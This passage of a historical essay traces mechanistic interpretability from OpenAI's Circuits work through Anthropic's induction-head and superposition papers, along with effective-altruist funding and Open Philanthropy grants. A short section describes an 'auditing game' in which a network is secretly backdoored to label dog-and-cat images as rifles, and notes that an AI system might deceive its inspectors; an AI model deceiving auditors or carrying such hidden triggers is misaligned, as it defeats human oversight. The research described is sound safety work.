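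If a neuron's preferred curve is rotated relative to another's, the pattern in its grid of weights is rotated too. The group called this symmetry "equivariance". The grids simplify the real network slightly, because InceptionV1 computes these connections in two steps and the researchers ignored a ReLU between them. The researchers also left many small weights unexplained.

In the most demanding test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the circuit. For *Curve Circuits*, they set the weights of a small network by hand, following the method they had found in InceptionV1. When they showed both networks drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, the handmade neurons responded in approximately the same way as the trained ones. This is strong evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence about the weights they left out, which could matter more in photographs than in drawings.

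Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the largest circuit his group had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He thought recurring patterns such as equivariance could narrow the gap, since a researcher who understands one of the ten curve neurons already knows most of what there is to know about the others.

### Dog heads

*Zoom In* describes a dog-head circuit that spans four layers. ImageNet contains over a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for recognising them. One set responds to heads facing left and another to heads facing right. The two sets inhibit each other over three layers, and then both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

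The network could have used a simpler method and responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. If L and R stand for the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right, a jumble detector might compute L + R. A simplified version of the circuit computes

ReLU(L − R) + ReLU(R − L)

Both formulas give 1 when L = 1 and R = 0. But when L and R are both 1, the jumble detector gives 2, while the circuit gives 0 because the two sides cancel.

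The positions of the weights also fit this explanation. For example, a head detector excites a neuron for a head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. But the network also has more direct connections that bypass the left and right pathways, and Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their explanation by editing the weights. They planned to do that in a later article, but the thread's list of articles does not include one on dog heads. The evidence for this circuit is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the curves.

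*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later tested the general idea that networks build shapes from simpler parts. Its method removed every weight that a chosen neuron didn't need for its response to a chosen set of images. A neuron that detects circles needed different weights for arcs at different rotations, but the same weights for arcs of different sizes at the same rotation. This fits the claim that a circle detector combines separate curves.

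### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons could not be explained this way. One in InceptionV1, which Olah had already discussed in *Feature Visualization*, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, which have nothing in common. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight covers 25 possible relationships, and nobody can interpret them separately.

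In InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads this feature across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network already had a neuron just for cars, the mixing was not a failure to distinguish them from dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was saving space by letting features share neurons, which they called superposition. Sharing causes little trouble if cars and dogs seldom appear together.

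The pruning study offers some hope of separating a neuron's meanings. It found that one neuron's responses to terriers and to metal cylinders used separable sets of weights. Dividing the same pictures into random halves instead gave sets that overlapped almost completely, so the separation was not just a result of splitting the images.

### Universality and the neurons in CLIP

Olah and colleagues had less evidence for universality than for their other claims, and they called that evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four well-known image networks, including AlexNet. In the same networks they had also seen high-low frequency detectors, which they hadn't expected to find. These respond to fine detail on one side and a smoother pattern on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, a later article in the thread, reports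 that they also respond to changes in detail where there is no object boundary.

Similar activations don't prove that two networks have the same feature, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs. To show that the same circuits form, researchers would have to match features across several layers and then compare the weights connecting them. If universality holds, researchers could build a catalogue of features and circuits and reuse it, instead of starting again with each new network. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, conclude that later studies support a weak form of universality but not the strong form, in which the same core features and circuits always appear.

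In 2021 Goh led a study of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text from the internet. *Three times Distill*, a summary in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, describes a neuron that responds to Spider-Man in photographs, comic drawings and written words. Olah told 80,000 Hours about another that responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". He called these neurons multimodal because they combine pictures and language.

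Neuroscientists had found neurons in people's brains that respond to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry or Jennifer Aniston, and to their names. Olah saw the resemblance between these neurons and CLIP's as further evidence for universality, along with the similarity between CLIP's early layers and those of other image networks. But similar responses don't show that a brain and a network compute them in the same way, and neuroscientists can't read the brain's weights to check. The neurons in CLIP are also harder to define than curve detectors. A neuron for Barack Obama fires weakly for Michelle Obama, and one for mornings fires for pictures of breakfast.

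### Why "mechanistic"

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, and he has confirmed this more than once. They trace its first public use to the Circuits thread. The word "mechanistic" appears in the contribution notes of *Zoom In*, which describe Olah's early attempts "to understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

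The distinction was useful in computer vision because saliency maps were still the main method there and researchers were losing trust in them after work such as Adebayo and colleagues' sanity checks. But language researchers had never relied mainly on saliency maps, and they already used "mechanism" to mean the way a network carries out a computation internally. Language researchers were easy to overlook because computer vision still dominated machine learning. Saphra examined the papers from a leading machine learning conference in 2020 and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

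### Where the ideas came from

*Zoom In* lists 44 references. Many are papers on image networks, including those by Erhan, Simonyan, Zeiler and Bau, and six are studies of the brain's visual system. None is about the risks of advanced AI. Five deal with networks trained on text, but these don't include any of the main probing papers, so the group was already neglecting probing research before it turned to language models.

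Some of the group's methods came from neuroscience. In 2019 the Stanford neuroscientist Brian Wandell criticised the group for not using tuning curves and pressed them to study whole families of neurons. Olah and colleagues say this made their work much stronger. The experiments with drawn curves followed earlier experiments on curve-detecting neurons in brains. Neuroscientists had also tested artificial networks themselves. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* describes how they showed AlexNet the simple shapes they had used to study V4, a visual area of the brain, and found that some units had similar responses to curvature.

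Other ideas came from biology and the history of science. Friends introduced Cammarata to circuit motifs, patterns that recur in many biological networks. Tom McGrath of DeepMind pointed out that interpretability resembled what the historian Thomas Kuhn called a science without a paradigm, in which researchers disagree about what to study and how to judge results. Olah and colleagues proposed testing claims about circuits as a natural scientist would. Someone who claims to understand a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do, and experiments can prove the prediction wrong.

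Olah had helped found Distill, so he had less reason than most authors to leave AI risk out of an article to satisfy reviewers. The references are therefore fairly good evidence that the methods came from outside effective altruism, though they don't show why the group wanted to use those methods.

### People connected to effective altruism

Olah is the only member of the group with well-documented ties to effective altruism, through his work as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. The Circuits articles mention no such ties for Cammarata, Goh, Schubert, Petrov or Carter.

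*Zoom In* thanks dozens of other people, including Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had also advised Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Dewey, who had worked on AI risk there. It also thanks many neuroscientists and vision researchers. Olah had presented the ideas at academic centres such as Mila in Montreal and the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The acknowledgements show that he still belonged to both circles, but they don't record what advice, if any, the safety researchers gave.

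### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

*Zoom In* had six authors, all employed by OpenAI, and it acknowledges OpenAI's institutional support. OpenAI had received money from Open Philanthropy. In March 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, to be paid at $10 million a year for three years, ending in 2020. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted a partnership that would give it some influence over OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the agreement.

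The grant was for general support, and none of it was set aside for interpretability. The payments overlapped with the Clarity team's first years and may have covered some of its costs. The grant's share of OpenAI's funding shrank once Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019. Effective altruist money helped support the company that employed Olah's group, but the terms of the grant do not show that Open Philanthropy chose the group's research or that the group needed its money.

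### What the group said about safety

*Zoom In* presents circuits as a way to make interpretability a science and doesn't mention AI safety. *Curve Detectors* says the group studied curves to understand neural networks better, and that a "fractal of beauty and structure" kept them studying them for months.

A few months before *Zoom In*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had given a different picture in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He wrote the post for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI safe, after long exchanges with Olah. The post lists four ways Olah thought interpretability could help with safety. The most important was auditing, which means inspecting a system before release and starting again if it has learned something dangerous. Auditing might not work if the system actively tried to deceive its inspectors.

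According to Hubinger, better auditing was one of the Clarity team's main research aims at the time. The team measured its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance by making it classify any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to use only interpretability tools to work out what had changed. The game tests whether researchers can use the tools to find problems reliably.

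Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs, and he was writing for people who already cared about safety. But he described research that the team was doing in 2019, so safety was already a practical aim by then, not a reason Olah added after leaving OpenAI. Hubinger also wrote that Olah had mostly not recorded these views, so the lack of discussion of safety in the Distill articles is weak evidence that it was unimportant to him.

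In his post introducing *Zoom In* to the forum, Hubinger also recalled Olah's belief that machine learning researchers should put understanding first, as natural scientists do. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that he did not have a very confident view of the safety problem, and that theorising about it without evidence could easily lead people astray. He preferred to study real systems and find out how they might fail.

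He hoped that researchers might one day understand a powerful AI system completely and be confident that it wasn't lying or manipulating anyone. If that proved too hard, they might still catch some problems before release. But he also thought it would be sad if AI were safe and people lived happily without understanding the world around them. He preferred what he called a microscope AI, a system that people would use to learn what it had discovered about the world.

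## Anthropic and the move to transformers, 2021–2022

Olah stopped leading OpenAI's interpretability research in December 2020 and joined Anthropic, where he and his colleagues tried to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for image classifiers. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself in May 2021 as an AI safety and research company led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The interpretability team published its work on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, which followed Distill in publishing long, illustrated articles with comments from other researchers.

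### The residual stream

A transformer is the type of network behind modern language models. It divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described these vectors as a shared channel called the residual stream. A layer never replaces what is in the channel. It reads the vector, computes something and adds the result:

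x₁ = x₀ + (output of layer 1)
x₂ = x₁ + (output of layer 2)

and so on. A matrix W_E produces the starting vector x₀ from the token, and another matrix, W_U, turns the final vector into a score for every token that might come next.

Because the layers only add to the stream, researchers can multiply out the weights and split the prediction into separate paths. The shortest path skips every layer and goes straight from the current token to the prediction:

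scores = W_U W_E × (current token)

This path can't use any earlier words, so all it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Researchers also could not study the residual stream one dimension at a time, the way Olah's group at OpenAI had studied individual neurons in image classifiers. Network Dissection had found that rotating the axes of a layer in an image classifier made its units less meaningful. In a transformer, rotating the axes of the residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it, doesn't change the model's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any one dimension to be meaningful. The stream is also crowded, because halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to it as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads delete old information to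 make room.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

Attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. If xᵢ is the vector of the current token and xⱼ that of an earlier one, a head first computes how much attention i pays to j:

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ)

The softmax makes the amounts add up to 1. The head then adds to the current token's vector

W_O W_V (Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + …)

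The matrices W_Q and W_K affect only which tokens an attention head attends to, and W_V and W_O affect only what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues called these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. If the attention pattern is held fixed, the whole output is a linear function of the tokens, so researchers can study each part separately.

To keep the mathematics manageable, they trained models with one or two layers of attention heads and none of the layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, that a normal transformer also has. In a one-layer model, they could write each circuit as a table with a row and a column for every token:

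QK table = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E
OV table = W_U W_O W_V W_E

One entry in the QK table might show how strongly "in" attends to an earlier "keep", and an entry in the OV table might show how much attending to "keep" raises the score of "mind". Together they help the model complete "keep … in mind". But with about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so knowing what each entry means is still far from understanding the whole model at once.

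The split between the QK and OV circuits explains a mistake these models make. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit then makes "mind" and "bay" more likely to come next. But the OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word is attending, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights. This was a small achievement, but it explained a failure by its mechanism, as circuits researchers had promised to do.

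They did not claim the mathematics as their own. Other researchers had already derived the same division into paths, and language researchers had studied attention heads for years. An anonymous member of LessWrong had used the additive structure of the stream in a method called the logit lens, which applies W_U to the vectors in earlier layers to see how a prediction develops. The 2021 paper cites the probing literature, which *Zoom In* had mostly ignored, but its stated aim was to explain a model's behaviour end to end rather than to describe attention patterns.

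### An induction head on A B A B A

A one-layer model can copy a word from earlier in the text, but it can't take into account what came before that word. With two layers, a head in the first layer can write information to the residual stream for a head in the second to read. In the small two-layer models, this mostly took the form of induction heads.

A model given the sequence A B A B A has to predict the next token. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. In the second layer, the induction head at the last position compares the current token, A, with these records. This example uses invented scores of 4 for a match and 0 for anything else.

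| Position | Token | Record of previous token | Match score | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 49% |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | B | A | 4 | 49% |
| 5 | A | B | 0 | 1% |

Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, the softmax gives each match 54.6/(54.6 + 54.6 + 3), or about 49% of the attention. The head's OV circuit then copies the tokens the head attends to, so B gets about 97% of the boost, A gets about 3%, and the model predicts B.

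This procedure does not depend on what A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested it on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English doesn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights. If the explanation is right, the QK circuit should match a token with itself and the OV circuit should make the token it copies more likely. By their measure, both were true of every induction head in the model.

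They later found a bug in their code that had affected one diagram. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit was somewhat more complicated than the simple account. It still showed the main connection, from the previous-token head to the induction heads.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models predict a text better as they read more of it, which researchers call in-context learning. In their 2022 paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. They measured this learning as the difference in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a drop of 0.4 means the right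 token typically gets about 1.5 (e^0.4) times as much probability.

The team followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning.

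That could be a coincidence, or both changes could have some other cause. So Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to let a single layer do the work of two. An attention head compares the current token with a vector called a key at each earlier position. They replaced each key kⱼ with a mixture of itself and the one before it,

s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where training sets s somewhere between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner than before.

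The best evidence came from removing heads from trained models. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, because those heads help with ordinary prediction, and context can improve a model's predictions more when its ordinary prediction is worse.

Olsson and colleagues could not repeat this test on their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. The cost of testing every head grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a model ten times as large costs about 21 times as much to test. They graded their own evidence according to how well it supported a modest claim and a strong one:

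| Claim about induction heads | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

In the 13-billion-parameter model they also found heads that copied random sequences but could do something more complex too. One helped to translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that should come next in the earlier version of the sentence. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, and placed about 65% of its attention correctly. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than copy in large models, but Olsson and colleagues chose the heads because they were interesting, so the examples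 can't show how much such heads contribute. Larger models also have more heads to combine in other ways, and if those combinations form at the same time as the induction heads, they could account for more of the improvement.

Another problem is that the score is about 0.4 for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger one is much better at using a prompt. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, before the score starts counting. Explaining the score is therefore not the same as explaining what people find impressive about in-context learning in large models. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024), a study of how these heads form, says only that they "may be critical" for in-context learning.

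### Five features in two dimensions

The 2021 paper covered little about MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The team had found most neurons in these layers very hard to interpret, and suspected superposition, the idea from *Zoom In* that features share neurons so that a network needs fewer of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough for them to observe superposition directly.

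The network receives a list of n features, x, and has to squeeze it into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then recover the original:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and b is a list of constants, called biases, that training also adjusts. Each feature is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is the sparsity, so a high S means that the features are rarely active. Training minimises

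L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and examples, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network could give the whole dimension to one feature and ignore the other. Or it could set W = (1, −1), which points the features in opposite directions. With b = 0, three inputs show what happens:

- If x = (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and Wᵀh = (0.8, −0.8). The ReLU turns the negative number into 0, and the network recovers (0.8, 0) exactly.
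- If x = (0, 0.6), then h = −0.6, and the network recovers (0, 0.6).
- If x = (0.8, 0.6), then h = 0.2, and the network returns (0.2, 0), which is badly wrong.

Sharing therefore fails only when both features are active, which is why sparsity matters. If each feature is active half the time, sharing fails in 25% of cases, but if each is active 5% of the time, it fails in only 0.25%. In the sparser case, a network that ignored the second feature would be wrong 5% of the time. Sharing also depends on the ReLU, since without it the −0.8 in the first line would remain as an error. A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

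When the network had two dimensions for five features of different importance, and all the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became active less often, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually it stored all five. When the features were equally important and active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon.

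The angles between the directions explain how five features fit. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. If the directions have length 1 and only one feature is active, with value 1, the readings before the ReLU are cos 72°, or 0.31, for its two neighbours and cos 144°, or −0.81, for the two features further away. The ReLU removes the negative readings but leaves the two false readings of 0.31. A negative bias can remove those. If b is −0.45 and the directions are lengthened so that their squared length is 1.45, the reading is 1 for the active feature and 0 for all the others. But a feature with a true value of 0.5 now has a reading of only 0.28. The trained network had a slight negative bias, a compromise between removing false readings and preserving true ones.

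Elhage and colleagues also showed that a network can compute with features stored this way. They trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Giving each feature its own neurons takes two per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

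Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the AI safety group Redwood Research repeated many of the experiments from an early draft, so the basic results are solid. Their implications for real language models are less clear. The team had chosen the features in its experiments and made them sparse, so it knew the right answers in advance, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the pentagons, which seemed to them almost too elegant. They did not claim to have invented the idea of superposition. Earlier research on word vectors had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings is a sum of vectors for each meaning, and mathematicians had long studied how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a shorter one.

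### Who invested in Anthropic

People connected with effective altruism led Anthropic's first two funding rounds, which raised $704 million in total. Anthropic announced the size of the first round, and Tech Brew (2021) and AI Business reported who took part. Anthropic named the investors in the second round, and a page about the company on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, gives the amount.

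| Round | Amount | Led by | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

Moskovitz's foundation was the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, and Tallinn had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was then among the best-known donors in effective altruism. Ellison and Singh were senior figures in his companies. Schmidt, the former head of Google, does not fit this pattern of ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz is named as an investor only in the first round.

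FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay creditors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who had led Anthropic's largest early funding round, therefore no longer had a stake in the company, but Anthropic kept the money he had invested.

This is a much closer financial tie than Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. It is also a different kind of tie, because Tallinn and Bankman-Fried bought shares in a company that could make them money rather than giving grants for interpretability research.

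### Large models and cheap experiments

Anthropic said in 2021 that it would spend its first funding round on "computationally-intensive research" to develop large AI systems that were steerable, interpretable and robust. Interpretability was one of the qualities it wanted in its models, but most of the expense it described was for building the models. Counting the $704 million as interpretability spending would greatly overstate the field's funding.

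The three papers depended on Anthropic's resources to very different degrees. The networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* are tiny, and outsiders repeated the experiments with their own code. The two-layer transformers in the 2021 paper were also small. The work on in-context learning used models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained for its wider research. According to the contribution notes to the 2021 paper, even its ideas about small models drew on experiments with large ones, and most of Anthropic's technical staff had helped build the training system. The team's own tools included Garcon, a library that let researchers inspect the activations of a model of any size.

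The investors' money gave the team access to the internals of large, recent language models, which universities would have struggled to provide. But the theory of attention heads and the superposition result, on which later researchers relied heavily, did not require hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic paid the salaries of the people who produced them, and a university or another company could have afforded to do the same.

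### The early team

The 2021 paper has 25 authors and involved a large part of Anthropic, which had only about 40 employees by its second funding round. The author list marks three people as core research contributors: Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson. Olah led the project, discovered induction heads, developed the basic ideas of the framework and wrote the first draft. Elhage built Garcon and found the neurons that seemed to clear space in the residual stream, Olsson examined dozens of neurons and heads, and Nanda worked on how heads combine. Dario Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy years earlier, contributed heavily to how the paper presented its purpose.

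Of the six people on OpenAI's original Circuits project, only Olah is an author. Gabriel Goh and Nick Cammarata appear in the acknowledgements. Olah was therefore the main link between OpenAI's interpretability work and Anthropic's.

The contribution notes record what people did, but not where they had worked before or what they thought about effective altruism. Joining an AI safety company is not enough to show that someone belonged to the movement. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the superposition paper, is the clearest example of someone who came to the subject another way. He was at Harvard and had worked on saliency maps in 2017. For the 2022 paper, he introduced the method for calculating the network's exact losses and began the study of how correlated features are arranged.

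The people around the team are better documented. The superposition paper includes comments from researchers who had discussed early results with the team. Spencer Becker-Kahn was at the Future of Humanity Institute and in the MATS training programme, Evan Hubinger was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Kshitij Sachan was at Redwood Research. Others had no such affiliation. Tom McGrath worked at DeepMind, Fred Zhang was a doctoral student in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, and Adam Jermyn had been an astrophysicist. The team also took advice from Piotr Indyk, who had helped prove one of the theorems it used. In 2020 *Zoom In* had thanked a long list of neuroscientists and vision researchers, but by 2022 AI safety researchers were much more prominent among the people who checked and extended the work.

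### A new subject or the old one

The research questions carried over from OpenAI. Elhage and colleagues presented the 2021 paper as an attempt to do with transformers what the Circuits thread had done with InceptionV1, and the idea of superposition had already appeared in *Zoom In*. Anthropic's first funding announcement listed circuits and the neurons in CLIP among its team's earlier research, so investors were backing an existing programme. The timing also makes it unlikely that investors chose the direction of the research. In December 2021 the team wrote that the framework had grown out of conversations over the past year, so it began some months before the company announced any investment. Both transformer papers came out before Bankman-Fried's funding round.

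The team did switch to studying transformers. Attention heads have no equivalent in InceptionV1, and the team had to develop new mathematics for them. The simplest explanation for the switch is that language models had become the most capable AI systems and Anthropic was building them. OpenAI was building them too, so Olah might well have switched to transformers even if he had stayed there.

The papers also discuss safety far more openly than the Distill articles had. Olsson and colleagues call confidence in the safety of neural networks their "ultimate motivation". They also discuss mesa-optimisation, a hypothesis from AI safety research that a trained model might contain an optimiser with its own aims, and report no evidence of one. The superposition paper explains that a complete list of a model's features might help researchers establish that it would never deliberately deceive anyone.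 According to Hubinger, Olah's group already had a safety aim in 2019, but at Anthropic the researchers began to cite it in print as a reason for choosing their next problem.

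## Grants, training programmes and safety groups, 2021–2024

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply for grants to study the safety of neural networks, with interpretability as one of four eligible subjects. Until then, most of the large sums that effective altruists put into interpretability had gone to the companies that employed Olah. Over the next three years effective altruists also funded professors, students and independent researchers directly, while new training programmes taught people who had never worked on neural networks.

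### The 2021 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* (2021) offered up to $1 million per project, for up to two years, to applicants in universities, in companies or working alone. Interpretability was one of its four subjects. The other three were measuring risks, improving the human feedback that developers use to train models, and making models truthful. Applicants had to explain how their results could help prevent the failures that worried Open Philanthropy, or otherwise reduce the risk of power-seeking AI systems taking control of the future from humanity. Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who ran the programme, said they would examine these explanations critically. Applicants had to make this case whatever their own reasons for doing the work, so the applications are poor evidence of motive.

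Olah wrote the interpretability part of Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on AI alignment. The LessWrong version, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), lists only Bergal and Beckstead as having posted it. They explained that Olah was the author but that they didn't want to commit him to answering comments.

Olah divided safety problems into those a developer can anticipate and those nobody thinks to test for. Programmers catch many of the second kind in ordinary software by reading the code, and he wanted to make this possible for neural networks. As evidence that it might work, he mentioned the CLIP study, in which researchers had found neurons related to pregnancy, mental health and parental status. Few people would have thought to test for these, because most research on bias dealt with race and gender.

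He hoped somebody would fully reverse engineer one modern network. The closest anyone had come was with InceptionV1, where researchers had explained about 30% of the neurons. He suggested looking for new features and circuits, finding ways to study much larger models, and dealing with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. An auditor can recognise bias if a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, but can't tell what the connection means if a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

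For larger models, he hoped to find structure that would reduce the work. Equivariance, the repetition of one circuit at different orientations, had already simplified some circuits in the early layers of image networks by a factor of up to 50. He also imagined researchers finding that 0.1% of a language model's neurons handled all its social reasoning, so that auditors looking for deliberate deception could start there.

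All three suggestions continued work that Olah's group had begun at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had asked the person leading an existing programme what the programme needed, rather than identifying a neglected problem and paying researchers to take it up. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a reply on the forum, suggests that opinion among people worried about AI had also followed the research. Its author was "significantly more interested and optimistic" about mechanistic interpretability than four years earlier.

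### Who received the money

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Its page *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed a total of $14,459,002 for all subjects. Open Philanthropy had raised that figure to $15,700,072 by March 2024, and Good Ventures' page of the same name lists $16,604,737 after an update in May 2025. The pages don't divide the total by subject or recipient, so they don't show how much went to interpretability.

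The latest list has 24 names, including six under interpretability who all worked at universities: David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli, Roger Grosse and Yonatan Belinkov. The original list also had four people with no institution beside their names, two of them apparently for interpretability. Later versions omit these four, which makes the programme look more academic than it was.

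Several of the six had studied the insides of neural networks for years. Bau had led Network Dissection in 2017, Belinkov had helped found the BlackboxNLP workshop, and Fong had written her doctorate under Andrea Vedaldi, one of the inventors of saliency maps. Samuel Bowman of New York University had worked on probes but received money for research on human feedback, so the programme did not always push language researchers towards circuits.

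### ROME

Bau and Belinkov had just written *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) with Kevin Meng and Alex Andonian. They tried to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, and then to change it. They called their editing method ROME, for rank-one model editing.

To locate a fact, they ran the model three times. On the first run, they gave it "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. On the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. On the third, they kept the noise but restored one of the saved activations to see how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. This is activation patching with noise in place of a second sentence. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, restoring the output of MLP layers near the middle had a large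 effect, mostly at the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts. They treated one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a table that turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value v, which stands for what the model knows about it. To change a fact, they needed W to turn the key k* into a new value v*, while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. The solution is

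W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

where C describes how the keys for ordinary text vary together.

In an invented example, the value (1, 0) means "in Paris" and (0, 1) means "in Rome". The Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0), the Louvre has the key (0, 1), and W turns both into (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome adds (−1, 1) to the first column of W and nothing to the second. The Eiffel Tower's value becomes (0, 1), while the Louvre stays in Paris. If the Louvre's key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the same edit would also move its value towards Rome, 60% as far as the Eiffel Tower's. An edit to one fact can therefore change others whose keys overlap with its key.

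The edits worked even when the researchers rephrased the question, which suggests that the edits had changed more than one memorised sentence. This did not prove that the researchers had found where the fact was stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers picked out by the restoration test were not reliably the best ones to edit.

The paper's acknowledgements list an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy to Meng, Bau and Belinkov, and also name DARPA, the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation. The first version of the paper went online in February 2022, two months before the award date of the Open Philanthropy funding. Effective altruist money may have helped pay for later work on the paper, but it is unlikely to explain why the researchers chose the subject.

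### Grants to other academic laboratories

Open Philanthropy continued to fund Bau's work on large language models at Northeastern University. It also paid for Sam Marks, who had trained as a mathematician, to join the laboratory as a postdoctoral researcher, according to its *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. Atticus Geiger, who had developed interchange interventions at Stanford, received a grant for his new research group. The grant covered research, free teaching materials on mechanistic interpretability and a mentoring programme.

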